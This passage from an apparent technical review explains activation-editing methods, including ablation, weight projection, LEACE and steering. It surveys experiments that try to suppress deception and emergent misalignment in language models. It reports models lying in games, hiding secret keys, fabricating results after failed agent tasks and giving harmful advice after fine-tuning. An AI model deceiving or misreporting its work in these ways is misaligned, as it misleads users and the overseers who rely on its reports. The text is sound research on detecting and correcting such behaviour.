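All of these edits change activations while the model runs. An auditor can make ablation permanent by changing the weights. Kim and colleagues write out what a layer adds to the residual stream. One contribution comes from attention, and a second comes from the MLP, which processes each token separately:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_\ell z^{\text{attn}}_\ell + W^{\text{mlp}}_\ell z^{\text{mlp}}_\ell$$

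Here each $z$ is a component's internal activations, and each $W$ is a matrix of weights that turns them into something to add to the stream. The permanent edit replaces every such matrix with

$$W' = W - d\,(d^\top W)$$

The entries of $d^\top W$ give the amount of $d$ in each column of $W$, and the edit subtracts that amount of $d$ from the column. For example, if the secrecy direction $d$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the column (3, 4, 1) contains 5 times $d$, and subtracting (3, 4, 0) leaves (0, 0, 1). The component's output is a weighted sum of these columns, so after the edit it can no longer write along $d$.

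This has the same effect as ablating $d$ after every write. Suppose $h$ already carries none of the feature, and a component adds $w$. Because $h \cdot d = 0$, ablating the sum gives

$$(h + w) - \big((h + w) \cdot d\big)\, d = h + \big(w - (w \cdot d)\, d\big)$$

The left side is the result of ablating after the component writes, and the right side is the result of using the edited weights. For example, suppose the ablated vector is (−0.16, 0.12, 6) and the component writes (3, 4, 1). The sum is (2.84, 4.12, 7), and ablating it leaves (−0.16, 0.12, 7). The edited weights would write (0, 0, 1) instead, which gives the same result. The next component therefore receives the same vector and computes the same $z$ in both versions, so they match throughout the model.

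For this to hold, the auditor has to edit everything that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings that start it and any constant terms. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested a partial edit, projecting a small group of directions out of six matrices in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 96 attention and MLP matrices that write to the stream. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model's activations, about 97% of what the extraction found lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear.

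The match also requires the same $d$ at every layer. If each layer has its own direction, a layer that can't write along its direction may still receive a component along it from earlier layers.

Some other edits can also be made in the weights. Steering at every token adds a constant vector, and mean ablation applies a projection and then adds a constant vector. Clamping depends on the latent's activity, so part of the SAE's encoder must run alongside the model.

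### Concept erasure

A concept may still be detectable after ablating a direction. If deceptive and honest activations differ on average by (3, 4, 1), ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves a difference of (0, 0, 1), which a linear probe could still detect. Concept erasure uses labelled examples and aims to remove all the information that a given type of classifier could use to tell the classes apart.

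The best-known method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), introduced by Belrose and colleagues (2023). After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations and always gives the same answer. This holds for log-loss and any other convex loss (one whose graph never bends downwards), but the guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy. Belrose and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds exactly when every group of examples, as defined by the concept, has the same average activations. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average point, so groups with the same average activations get the same average score. With a convex loss, letting the scores vary around that average can't reduce the expected loss.

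Ablating the exact difference between the two averages would also meet this condition. LEACE meets it with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For a concept with two values, such as deceptive and honest, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\;\delta$$

where δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together (and which this form assumes to be invertible). Like ablation, the edit moves $x$ along a single direction. It decides how far to move by giving more weight to the numbers that vary little, where a given difference between the groups is more informative.

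The guarantee covers the average over all examples, and it can fail within a subgroup. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, and tested a classifier that predicts each person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE had equalised the averages for men and women overall, but not for male and female nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes LEACE's global guarantee from one that holds within each category of a task. An auditor could have the same problem if the model represented deception differently in cases of failed payments and failed emails.

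A more basic limitation is that a language model isn't a linear classifier. Suppose deceptive activations sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and honest ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and no linear classifier can get a lower expected log-loss than a constant guess. A linear rule can still be more accurate, since labeling a point deceptive when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ gets three of the four points right, compared with two for a constant guess. A non-linear classifier can get all four. For example, the outputs of two neurons computing $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $\max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$ add up to 2 for every deceptive point and 0 for every honest one. A model's later layers contain many thousands of neurons that could do something similar.

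*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a four-quadrant layout like this one to show that even a softmax classifier, which turns linear scores into probabilities, can recover an erased concept. With four possible answers, the classifier can identify the quadrant, which reveals the concept. A language model's last step is also a softmax, over thousands of possible tokens, so researchers had been wrong to argue that it couldn't recover erased information because it was linear.

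Non-linear erasure is much harder to guarantee. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) blocked particular non-linear classifiers, but other kinds could still detect the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a method guaranteed to block all non-linear classifiers under ideal conditions. Training may not reach those conditions, but the method did well against non-linear probes in practice. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every non-linear classifier without destroying other information is intractable in general. They also point to evidence that networks encode many concepts linearly, in which case linear erasure might often be enough.

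To erase a concept throughout a model, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, starting with the first, because each edit changes what later layers receive. They tested this on parts of speech, which are much broader than deception, and called for experiments on narrower concepts.

### Layer, token position and strength

An edit at one layer lasts only until a later layer writes the feature back, so Jalal-Kamali ablated the feature at all 80 layers. Steering at a single layer must come after the model has formed the concept, but early enough for the remaining layers to act on the change. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues steered the same Llama model towards honesty and got the best results around layer 26. The best layer for compassion was 29, and strong uniform steering beyond layer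 30 badly damaged the text's coherence.

The auditor can apply the edit at every token or only at the ones the model generates. Editing at the prompt's tokens affects how the model understands what it reads, so an agent with its secrecy feature suppressed everywhere might fail to notice that an email is a scam. Editing only the response avoids this, but attention in later layers can copy the removed information back from the unedited prompt. A weight edit doesn't offer this choice because it applies to every token of every conversation.

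Researchers report strength in different units, so α = 5 in one experiment may be much stronger than α = 5 in another. Templeton and colleagues measure it in multiples of a latent's maximum activity. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used 0.4 times the median length of the residual stream. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used strengths up to the residual stream's average length. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some combinations of layer and strength in that study.

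The strength can also vary from token to token. Herbster and colleagues set a threshold $m$ on an honesty direction and left every token above it alone. For tokens below it, one of their methods reflects the activations across the threshold:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - h \cdot d)\, d \quad \text{if } h \cdot d < m$$

With $m = 4$ and $\alpha = 1$, a token at 3.6 moves to 4.4, a token at 1 moves to 7, and a token at 5 stays at 5. The model kept more of its general abilities with this edit than with uniform steering.

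### Reversibility and cost

| Edit | Secrecy left in the three-number example | How to undo it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, α = −5 | −1.4 | Stop adding the vector | One vector addition per token |
| Clamping to $c$ | $c$, if the latent measures secrecy exactly | Stop clamping | A trained SAE |
| Zero ablation | 0 | Stop ablating | A dot product and a subtraction at each edit |
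| Mean ablation, average 1 | 1 | Stop ablating | The same, plus an average over ordinary text |
| Weight projection | 0 | Restore the original weights | A one-off change, with no cost while running |
| LEACE | Depends on the labelled examples | Stop applying it | Labelled examples and a covariance matrix for each edited layer |

The compute needed to run an edit is rarely a reason to prefer one edit over another. In Llama 3.3 70B, the residual stream holds 8,192 numbers, and ablating a direction after both writes in all 80 layers takes about 5 million arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 140 billion for the model itself. Most of the compute and labour goes into training an SAE or collecting labelled examples beforehand. Fitting LEACE at every layer took up to 500 gigabytes of storage in experiments by Belrose and colleagues.

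Whether an edit can be undone matters to an auditor. An edit made while the model runs exists only in the code around the model, so anyone who loads the weights without that code gets the original behaviour. A weight projection changes the weights themselves, so it is present wherever they are loaded. The developer can undo it exactly if they kept the deleted row $d^\top W$ for each matrix, but someone who has only the edited weights can't calculate those rows. An auditor's certificate therefore has to specify whether it covers the weights alone or the weights running with particular code.

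## Experiments that suppress deception features

Several teams have applied these edits to models that were lying or hiding something, with seemingly contradictory results. Suppressing ten features in one small model exposed a secret on every prompt where the model had been hiding it, but adjusting more than a hundred deception latents in a much larger model didn't stop it from lying about its role in a game. The researchers defined deception differently and chose what to edit in different ways, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

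### Turning features up in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues first induced deception by clamping Claude 3 Sonnet's secrecy latent to five times its maximum. Reasoning in a scratchpad before answering, the model planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. The latent can therefore produce deception, but the model may not need it to deceive.

The researchers then tried to correct a false claim by the model. When they asked it to forget a word, it said it had, which a transformer can't do while the word is still in the conversation. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. When they clamped that feature to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

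An auditor might well have deleted the internal-conflict latent, because it was active right before a false statement. That would have been a mistake, since the model became truthful when the researchers increased the latent's activation. The example is only one prompt, though, and it is doubtful that it involves deception at all. The user had asked the model to forget the word, so the model may just have been going along with the request.

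### Secrets and lies that the prompt asks for

The most complete success is in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026). Each of its 100 prompts gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, a secret key such as "xhf2l1jk", told it to hide the key, and included a user's request for it. A reply counted as deceptive if it didn't reveal the key.

The researchers used transcoders to trace links from words like "hidden" and "confidential" towards the model's answer, and noted features for secrecy, concealment and negation along those links. They kept only the 112 features that flipped a reply when steered. When they suppressed the ten that appeared most often across the prompts, the model revealed the key on every prompt where it had previously hidden it.

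Two of the ten features, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", fed into far more features than the other eight did. Suppressing just these two also exposed the key every time. Suppressing one of the 28 possible pairs of the other eight exposed it 45.8% of the time on average.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. The system prompt told the model to keep the key hidden, so a model that withheld it was following instructions, and a company that had deployed the model would say the edited version leaks passwords. Some of the success also comes from how the features were selected, because a feature entered the list only if steering it had already flipped a reply to this kind of prompt. The control features came from the same list of 112, so the comparison shows that some concealment features matter more than others, but not what would have happened if the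 researchers had steered unrelated features equally hard.

The experiment subtracted five times each feature's activity, so a feature with an activity of 3 ended up at 3 − 15 = −12. This reverses the feature instead of removing it. The experiment tested no other multiplier.

The best reason for doubt is that when Lim and colleagues turned the same ten features up, the model revealed the key on 50% of the prompts where it had been hiding it. Only 21% of the replies that had revealed the key switched to hiding it. If the features simply controlled concealment, turning them up should have kept the model hiding the key. One explanation is that any large edit disrupts the model's ability to follow the instruction. Another is that a model with its secrecy features at six times their normal strength talks about the secret so much that it reveals it. Either way, some of the 100% may have little to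 do with removing a tendency to conceal.

*Rift* tested a direction computed from lies and got the opposite result. The lies came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was instructed to play a fiction game in which the true answer was wrong. The direction was the average difference between the model's activations when it lied and when it answered honestly. Adding it to an honest run should produce a lie, and subtracting it from a lying run should restore the honest answer.

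Adding the direction made the model give nonsense answers, such as "Harmony" instead of "Mercury" and "Snowfall" instead of "Everest". It first appeared to work on all eight test facts because the correct word had disappeared from every answer. When success required a specific, plausible false answer, the score fell to 0 out of 8 at every layer and strength. At moderate strength, adding the direction made the model say that it wasn't sure. Subtracting the direction did not restore the truth in any of the eight lying runs.

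*Rift* concludes that deception is readable but not writable in these models, and contrasts the failed steering with an AUC of 0.93 for reading deception (0.5 is guessing). The two results are only loosely comparable. The 0.93 comes from probes that transferred between three model families and measured how similar each activation was to the activations on 48 neutral prompts, while the steering vector was a plain difference of averages within one model. The vector may also have captured fiction more than deception, since a model pushed towards fiction might well answer "Snowfall", but a direction computed from lies in a bluffing game did no better. Zero successes in eight attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%.

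*Rift* also reports a small positive result in GPT-2 small, a much older model that the experimenter had trained to give wrong answers after a trigger word. Steering towards honesty raised the number of correct answers on triggered questions from an average of 7.7 to 10 out of 20. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports a larger effect on lies that the prompt explicitly requested, with a steering vector raising the rate of honest answers from 20% to 60%. The paper also tested zeroing out the attention heads whose removal reduced lying most. Removing more of these heads brought the rate of lying down towards the model's ordinary error rate. The steering result shows that directions computed from instructed lies can sometimes control lying, even if the one in *Rift* could not.

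### Lies in a game

An experiment on strategic deception should let the model decide whether to lie. *The Secret Agenda* does this with a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to secret teams. The model reads an invented transcript of the first rounds and learns that it is the hidden leader of one team. The other players then demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. The game has a law against lying, but the next president can pardon anyone who breaks it.

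All 38 models tested lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and a single lie was enough to be counted, so the result doesn't distinguish a model that lied once from one that always lies. The models did choose to lie, but bluffing is a normal part of such a game.

The researchers then looked at latents with deception-related labels in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Only the latent labeled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active during the lies. Those labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples. The same was true in some examples of a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information.

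The steering test used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire that could set each latent anywhere from −1 to +1. The team tried over 100 latents whose labels related to deception. The model kept claiming "I am a Snail" whichever one they adjusted, although it was the Slugmaster, the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them, as expected. Adjusting latents related to identity often made the model repeat itself incoherently.

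The banana result shows that the dashboard worked, and there is also evidence that the deception latents can affect the model's behavior. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with latents from Goodfire's SAE, including one with the same label as a latent that failed in the game, "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Adjusting a group of deception and roleplay latents changed how often the model claimed to be conscious and how accurately it answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the game, however, adjusting the deception latents didn't stop the model from lying about being a Snail.

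*The Secret Agenda* reports inactive latents in Gemma but steering experiments in Llama, so it is unclear whether the latents that failed to stop the lie were active before steering. If they were inactive, suppressing them would have changed little. The paper calls its steering results preliminary and describes them without giving rates.

*Among Us* (Golechha, 2025) partly tests whether features that detect deception can also reduce it. In this study, which used another hidden-role game, two SAE latents detected deception well, but steering with them did not make the model lie less. In this case at least, inactive latents don't explain the failure.

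### Steering at the moment of commitment

If a model reasons at length before it lies, an edit could target the point in its reasoning where it commits to the lie. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for that point in four models that write out their reasoning. They tested the models in five settings that gave them a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. The roles were a card player who could misstate its cards, a car seller who could hide defects, a job candidate who could invent a better offer, a paid maze guide, and a financial adviser on commission. Because the experimenters knew the hidden facts, a program could label each outcome without a human judge.

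They cut a model's reasoning off after sentence $k$, had the model finish it 50 times, and measured the share of deceptive endings, $\hat{p}(k)$. The effect of one sentence is the change in that share:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{p}(k) - \hat{p}(k-1)$$

If 20 of 50 endings were deceptive before a sentence and 40 of 50 after it, then $\Delta_k = 0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. Merrill and Srivastava call any rise above 0.3 a deceptive commitment. On average, the first commitment came a little after the middle of the reasoning. Commitments occurred in 58% of deceptive runs by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but only 16% of those by GPT-OSS-20B. In the other runs, an auditor would have no obvious moment to intervene.

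At a commitment sentence, Merrill and Srivastava replaced the activations of selected attention heads with activations from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. They selected the heads using only the card game, by estimating how much each replacement would reduce the probability of the deceptive sentence. Editing between 0.8% and 8.3% of a model's heads was enough to cut the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence by 45.5% to 75.4% on new card games, depending on the model. In the other four settings, editing the same heads cut it by 30.7% to 77.3%. Editing randomly chosen heads typically cut it by less than 15%, though the reduction reached about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B.

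These are large effects. Halving the probability of every token makes a 15-token sentence about 33,000 times less likely. But this only measures the probability of that exact sentence, and the model can still tell the same lie in other words.

The steering test is more informative because it counts actual deceptive outcomes. Merrill and Srivastava took 50 partial pieces of reasoning from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ten from each setting. Each stopped just before a commitment and usually led to deception. They then added an honest direction at the selected heads for the next 50 tokens. The share of deceptive endings fell in every setting, but the average fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%, so more than four-fifths of the deception remained.

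They call this a lower bound on what stronger steering could do, because the model's answer could change again after the 50 tokens. That is plausible, but stronger steering can also damage the text. The labels also don't always indicate deception. In the maze, any recommendation that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it is an honest mistake.

### Agents that hide failed tasks

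Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the forged return label in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*. Their agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, faced broken tools, missing files and files without the necessary information. Some agents admitted the problem, and others invented a file or a result without being told to lie.

The researchers computed an honest direction from 1,500 runs. Within each type of task, they subtracted the average activations of deceptive runs from those of honest runs, then averaged the differences over the types so that the direction wouldn't just reflect the type of task. In each new run, they added the direction at every layer, but only when a detector predicted deception.

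On 500 test runs, half of them deceptive without steering, the deception rate fell from 50.0% to 27.0%. The detector had flagged 264 runs, and steering affected them as follows:

| Outcome without steering | Flagged runs | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

In a realistic setting, steering corrected 121 of the 250 deceptive runs (48.4%) and made 13 of the 250 honest runs (5.2%) deceptive. This is a real improvement, and few of the runs broke down. But deception is usually much rarer than the 50% in this test. If the same rates held for 1,000 runs of which 50 were deceptive, steering would correct about 24 and corrupt about 49. It would reduce deception overall only if more than roughly 10% of runs were deceptive without it. A stricter detector would probably corrupt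 fewer runs, but it would also correct fewer.

Li and colleagues also picked the steering strength that gave the most honest outcomes on the test runs, which may slightly exaggerate the effect. They did not compare their direction with a random one, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from pushing the model towards honesty in particular.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B an incentive to mislead a user and collected the cases in which it made something up. Steering away from deception made 86.2% of these answers honest when the direction came from uninstructed deception, and 96.55% when it came from instructed deception. Random directions of the same strength made 35% of them honest. Both deception directions did far better, but without this control the whole change would have seemed to come from them. The sample is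 also small, since the first two percentages correspond to 25 and 28 out of 29 cases.

In Luikham's tests, the direction found from instructed lies also worked against lies the model chose for itself, which weakens one objection to experiments on instructed lies. It was slightly better at stopping fabrication than the direction found from uninstructed lies. The two did about equally well against omission, where the model leaves out a fact the user needs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average omission score fell from 49.7 to 17.4 with the instructed direction and to 14.0 with the uninstructed one.

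*Caught and Corrected*, a company post by Glover, reports an even stronger result. Glover computed a direction from lies that models chose to tell in 48 scenarios, such as selling a defective product or reporting on their own errors, then added an explicit order to hide the problem. Without steering, between 0% and 7% of answers were honest. Steering raised this to 77% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 89% for the 12-billion version, 99% for the 27-billion version and 88% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt asked for honesty instead, at most 11% of answers were honest.

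A response can have a low deception score and still be inaccurate. In one of Glover's examples, a sales assistant was selling a battery that loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. The steered model stopped concealing the defect but exaggerated it, telling the customer that the battery "degrades completely" and is "unfixable". The grading model gave this response a deception score of zero. Exaggeration may be good enough for an investigator who uses steering to extract admissions, but a repaired model has to be accurate.

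### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Model | Kind of deception | Basis for the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Instructed concealment | Features that flipped replies when steered | Key revealed on 100% of prompts where the model had hidden it |
| *Rift* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instructed lies | Average of lies minus honest answers | 0 of 8 lies corrected |
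| *The Secret Agenda* | Llama 3.3 70B | Uninstructed lies in a game | Labels | No lies prevented |
| Merrill and Srivastava | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Uninstructed, in five settings | Attention heads with a large estimated effect | Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Uninstructed, after failed tasks | Average of honest runs minus deceptive runs | Deception fell from 50.0% to 27.0% |
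| Luikham | Llama 3.1 70B | Uninstructed fabrication | Average of deceptive answers minus honest ones | 86–97% of fabrications became honest |
| Glover | Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B | Concealment under orders | Average difference, from uninstructed lies | Honest answers rose from 0–7% to 77–99% |

Llama 3.3 70B appears twice in the table, with nearly opposite results. *The Secret Agenda* tried more than 100 latents and couldn't stop it from lying with any of them, while Glover got honest answers 88% of the time. Model size can't explain the difference, but the methods also differed. Glover used a direction computed from the model's own lies, and *The Secret Agenda* used latents that another language model had labelled. A direction computed from lies can combine many latents, including some that nobody would think to label "deception". If the lie depends on such a combination, turning down one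 latent at a time might have very little effect.

The tasks also differ. The game rewards bluffing, and the model may treat a false claim about being a Snail differently from a false claim about a battery. Testing Glover's direction on the game, and the labelled latents on Glover's sales scenarios, would show whether the task or the choice of direction matters more.

Choosing a direction by its connection to real lies isn't sufficient, because *Rift* did that and failed. Glover suggests that writability improves with model size, and the rise from 77% to 99% across the three Gemma models is consistent with this. Size is probably not the only factor, though. *Rift*'s model was less than half the size of the smallest Gemma, but it also came from another family, and all its lies were instructed. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) used an even smaller model, with only 82 million parameters, but its lies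 were also instructed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Where researchers apply the edit may matter as much as the direction they use. Glover could detect deception at between 17 and 60 layers, depending on the model, but could correct it at only 3 to 9, so an auditor who picks a layer where a probe works well could pick one where steering does nothing. Luikham found a similar split between token positions. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A probe at that token predicted which uninstructed answers would be deceptive with only 53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, while a probe on the tokens of the answer itself reached 93%. A search that ranks directions by how well they detect lies could therefore miss the best ones for steering.

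The strength of the edit also matters, and the useful range can be narrow. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, Glover got the best results at a strength of 1.2. At 2.0, the model abandoned its answer and repeated that it needed to cover something up. Li and colleagues found that raising the strength from 2.0 to 2.5 reduced deception further but produced more invalid runs. If an experiment tries only one strength, as Lim and colleagues did, that strength can be too weak or too strong.

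None of the successes against uninstructed deception came from deleting a feature. Luikham subtracted a fixed amount of a deception direction, and the others added an honest direction. These edits push the model towards honesty whether or not any deception is present, and that push can make it more honest without removing whatever made it lie. The auditor in the opening story ablated one feature and expected the lying to stop. *The Secret Agenda* came closest to testing that idea directly by trying to turn down labelled latents one at a time, but the attempt failed.

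## Experiments that remove misbehaviour learned in fine-tuning

Feature editing has worked best on misbehaviour that researchers trained into a model. In such models, steering with a single latent has cut the rate of harmful answers from more than 20% to about 1%. Most of these experiments study emergent misalignment, which is less subtle than deception, and the researchers know which fine-tuning caused it.

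Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. None of the answers mentioned the security holes. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf notes that it did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The model apparently generalised from the intent that the examples implied, not from the code itself.

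### Persona latents in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 user questions for each subject, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but the correct answers didn't have this effect. When the model fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice was asked for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

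OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers, even though a reward is only a number, with no example of bad behaviour to copy. The model sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

To find the features involved, Wang and colleagues ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and compared the activity of 2.1 million latents. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. The strongest of the ten, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to get round a model's safety training by giving it a new persona. Several others were active on sarcasm, including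 long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

Turning up the toxic persona latent made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment, and the other nine latents could do this too. The same latents worked in models fine-tuned on different subjects. This is very close to the repair the auditor wants, because the search didn't depend on guessing a label and the latents it found changed the behaviour in both directions.

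The latents didn't all control the same behaviour, though. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't reduce its accuracy, whereas a latent for satire did reduce it. If an auditor suppressed only the toxic persona latent, the model might stop suggesting bank robbery but still get medical facts wrong.

### The same repair in other models

The result also holds in smaller open-weight models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four of them on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned. In Gemma 2 9B, raising the activation of a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the rate after medical fine-tuning from 27.5% to 1.25% (3 of 240 answers). In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a latent for claims about the assistant's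 role cut it from 22.9% to 1.7%.

Both of these repairs amplified a feature that fine-tuning had weakened, but suppressing a feature could also work. In Gemma 2, suppressing one for megalomaniacal declarations brought the rate of misalignment close to 1% on all three subjects. But the features that were best at causing misalignment were often poor at removing it, and the top ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across subjects. The models fine-tuned on security advice were also harder to repair than those fine-tuned on medical advice.

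Vetter and colleagues compared their chosen latents with 50 random ones per model, drawn from those whose activity had changed most. In Gemma 2, the chosen latents produced an average of 4.63% misaligned answers at the most effective strength that kept answers coherent, and the random ones produced 0.06%. The labels were therefore useful here, unlike in the Slugmaster game. However, this control tested whether latents could cause misalignment, not whether they could remove it. The best repairs were selected from about 30 candidates per model, so the repair results above probably overstate the effect a little.

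Ablation, which is closer to deleting a feature, has been less effective. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) computed a persona direction by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Ablating it over a few late layers of a Qwen2.5-32B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%. Ablating the persona direction at every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the model less coherent. In a smaller Qwen model, Nadaf removed about 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%) by ablating a group of persona directions.

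Steering probably does better because it can push a feature past zero, which may make up for other causes that the edit doesn't touch. It can still leave a lot of misbehaviour. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model towards honesty then raised its MASK score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, depending on the method, but 20.8% to 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned. An auditor who checked only for honesty would have judged the steered model better than the original.

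### How little retraining it takes

A developer may not need to edit any features to repair such a model. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, although the advice was unrelated to the insecure code.

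Feature editing is less impressive as a repair because steering requires a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a search through thousands of latents, while retraining requires perhaps 150 ordinary examples.

Retraining may also be less thorough than it looks. In a wider set of tests, some misbehaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. It had apparently stopped generalising from the bad code without unlearning the code itself. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which general tests no longer detected emergent misalignment after later training on harmless data, but prompts resembling the original bad data still triggered it.

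Features look more useful for diagnosis. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good data, the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active once 5% of the data was bad, though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment questions. The misbehaviour appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer watching that latent could have thrown out the data before the model gave any harmful answers.

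### One latent, two faults

In their December 2025 case studies, Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributed to an answer, to two models. One had learned inaccurate health information and become broadly misaligned. The other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They ranked the latents separately for each model.

The same latent ranked first on both lists. It was most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and the words it promoted most included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Turning it up made a model provocative and aggressive, so the researchers called it the "provocative" latent. Turning it up in well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. No other latent they tested had as strong an effect on either.

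It is surprising that one latent could make a model both more hostile and more eager to agree. A possible but untested explanation is that it controls how extreme the model's answers are. An extreme answer to an open question about power might call for violence, and an extreme answer to an angry user might tell them they are completely right.

A shared latent would help the auditor if turning it down fixed both faults, but it would be of little use in identifying which fault a model has. The provocative latent could be active in a transcript with either fault, or in an ordinary political essay. The 53% and 40% also come from turning the latent up in models that were behaving well, so they don't show how much of the original misbehaviour depended on it. Vetter and colleagues found that a latent's ability to cause misalignment is a poor predictor of its ability to correct it.

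A single fault can also be controlled by more than one feature, since ten latents in GPT-4o could each control emergent misalignment. Even models with the same fault may not share a direction. Drake and Eberstadt computed persona directions from models fine-tuned on bad code, medical advice, financial advice and advice about extreme sports. After correcting for the way activations vary together in general, the cosine between the code and medical directions was 0.27, and no other pair exceeded 0.12. Ablating the code direction in the medical model didn't remove that model's misalignment.

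Nadaf came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In Qwen2.5-14B, the changes caused by medical, financial and sports fine-tuning had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. Much of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measured similarity. Drake and Eberstadt's cosine between finance and sports was 0.57 before their correction and 0.04 after it. The failed ablation is better evidence than these similarity figures because it tested whether an auditor could reuse a direction from one faulty model on another.

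### Where the features come from

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas during pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens any persona that would plausibly give them. Fine-tuning on insecure code could therefore make a model generally malicious by strengthening a malicious persona, which affects its answers on much more than code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises related work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that broad misalignment is a more stable solution than learning only the narrow task, and fits the training data better.

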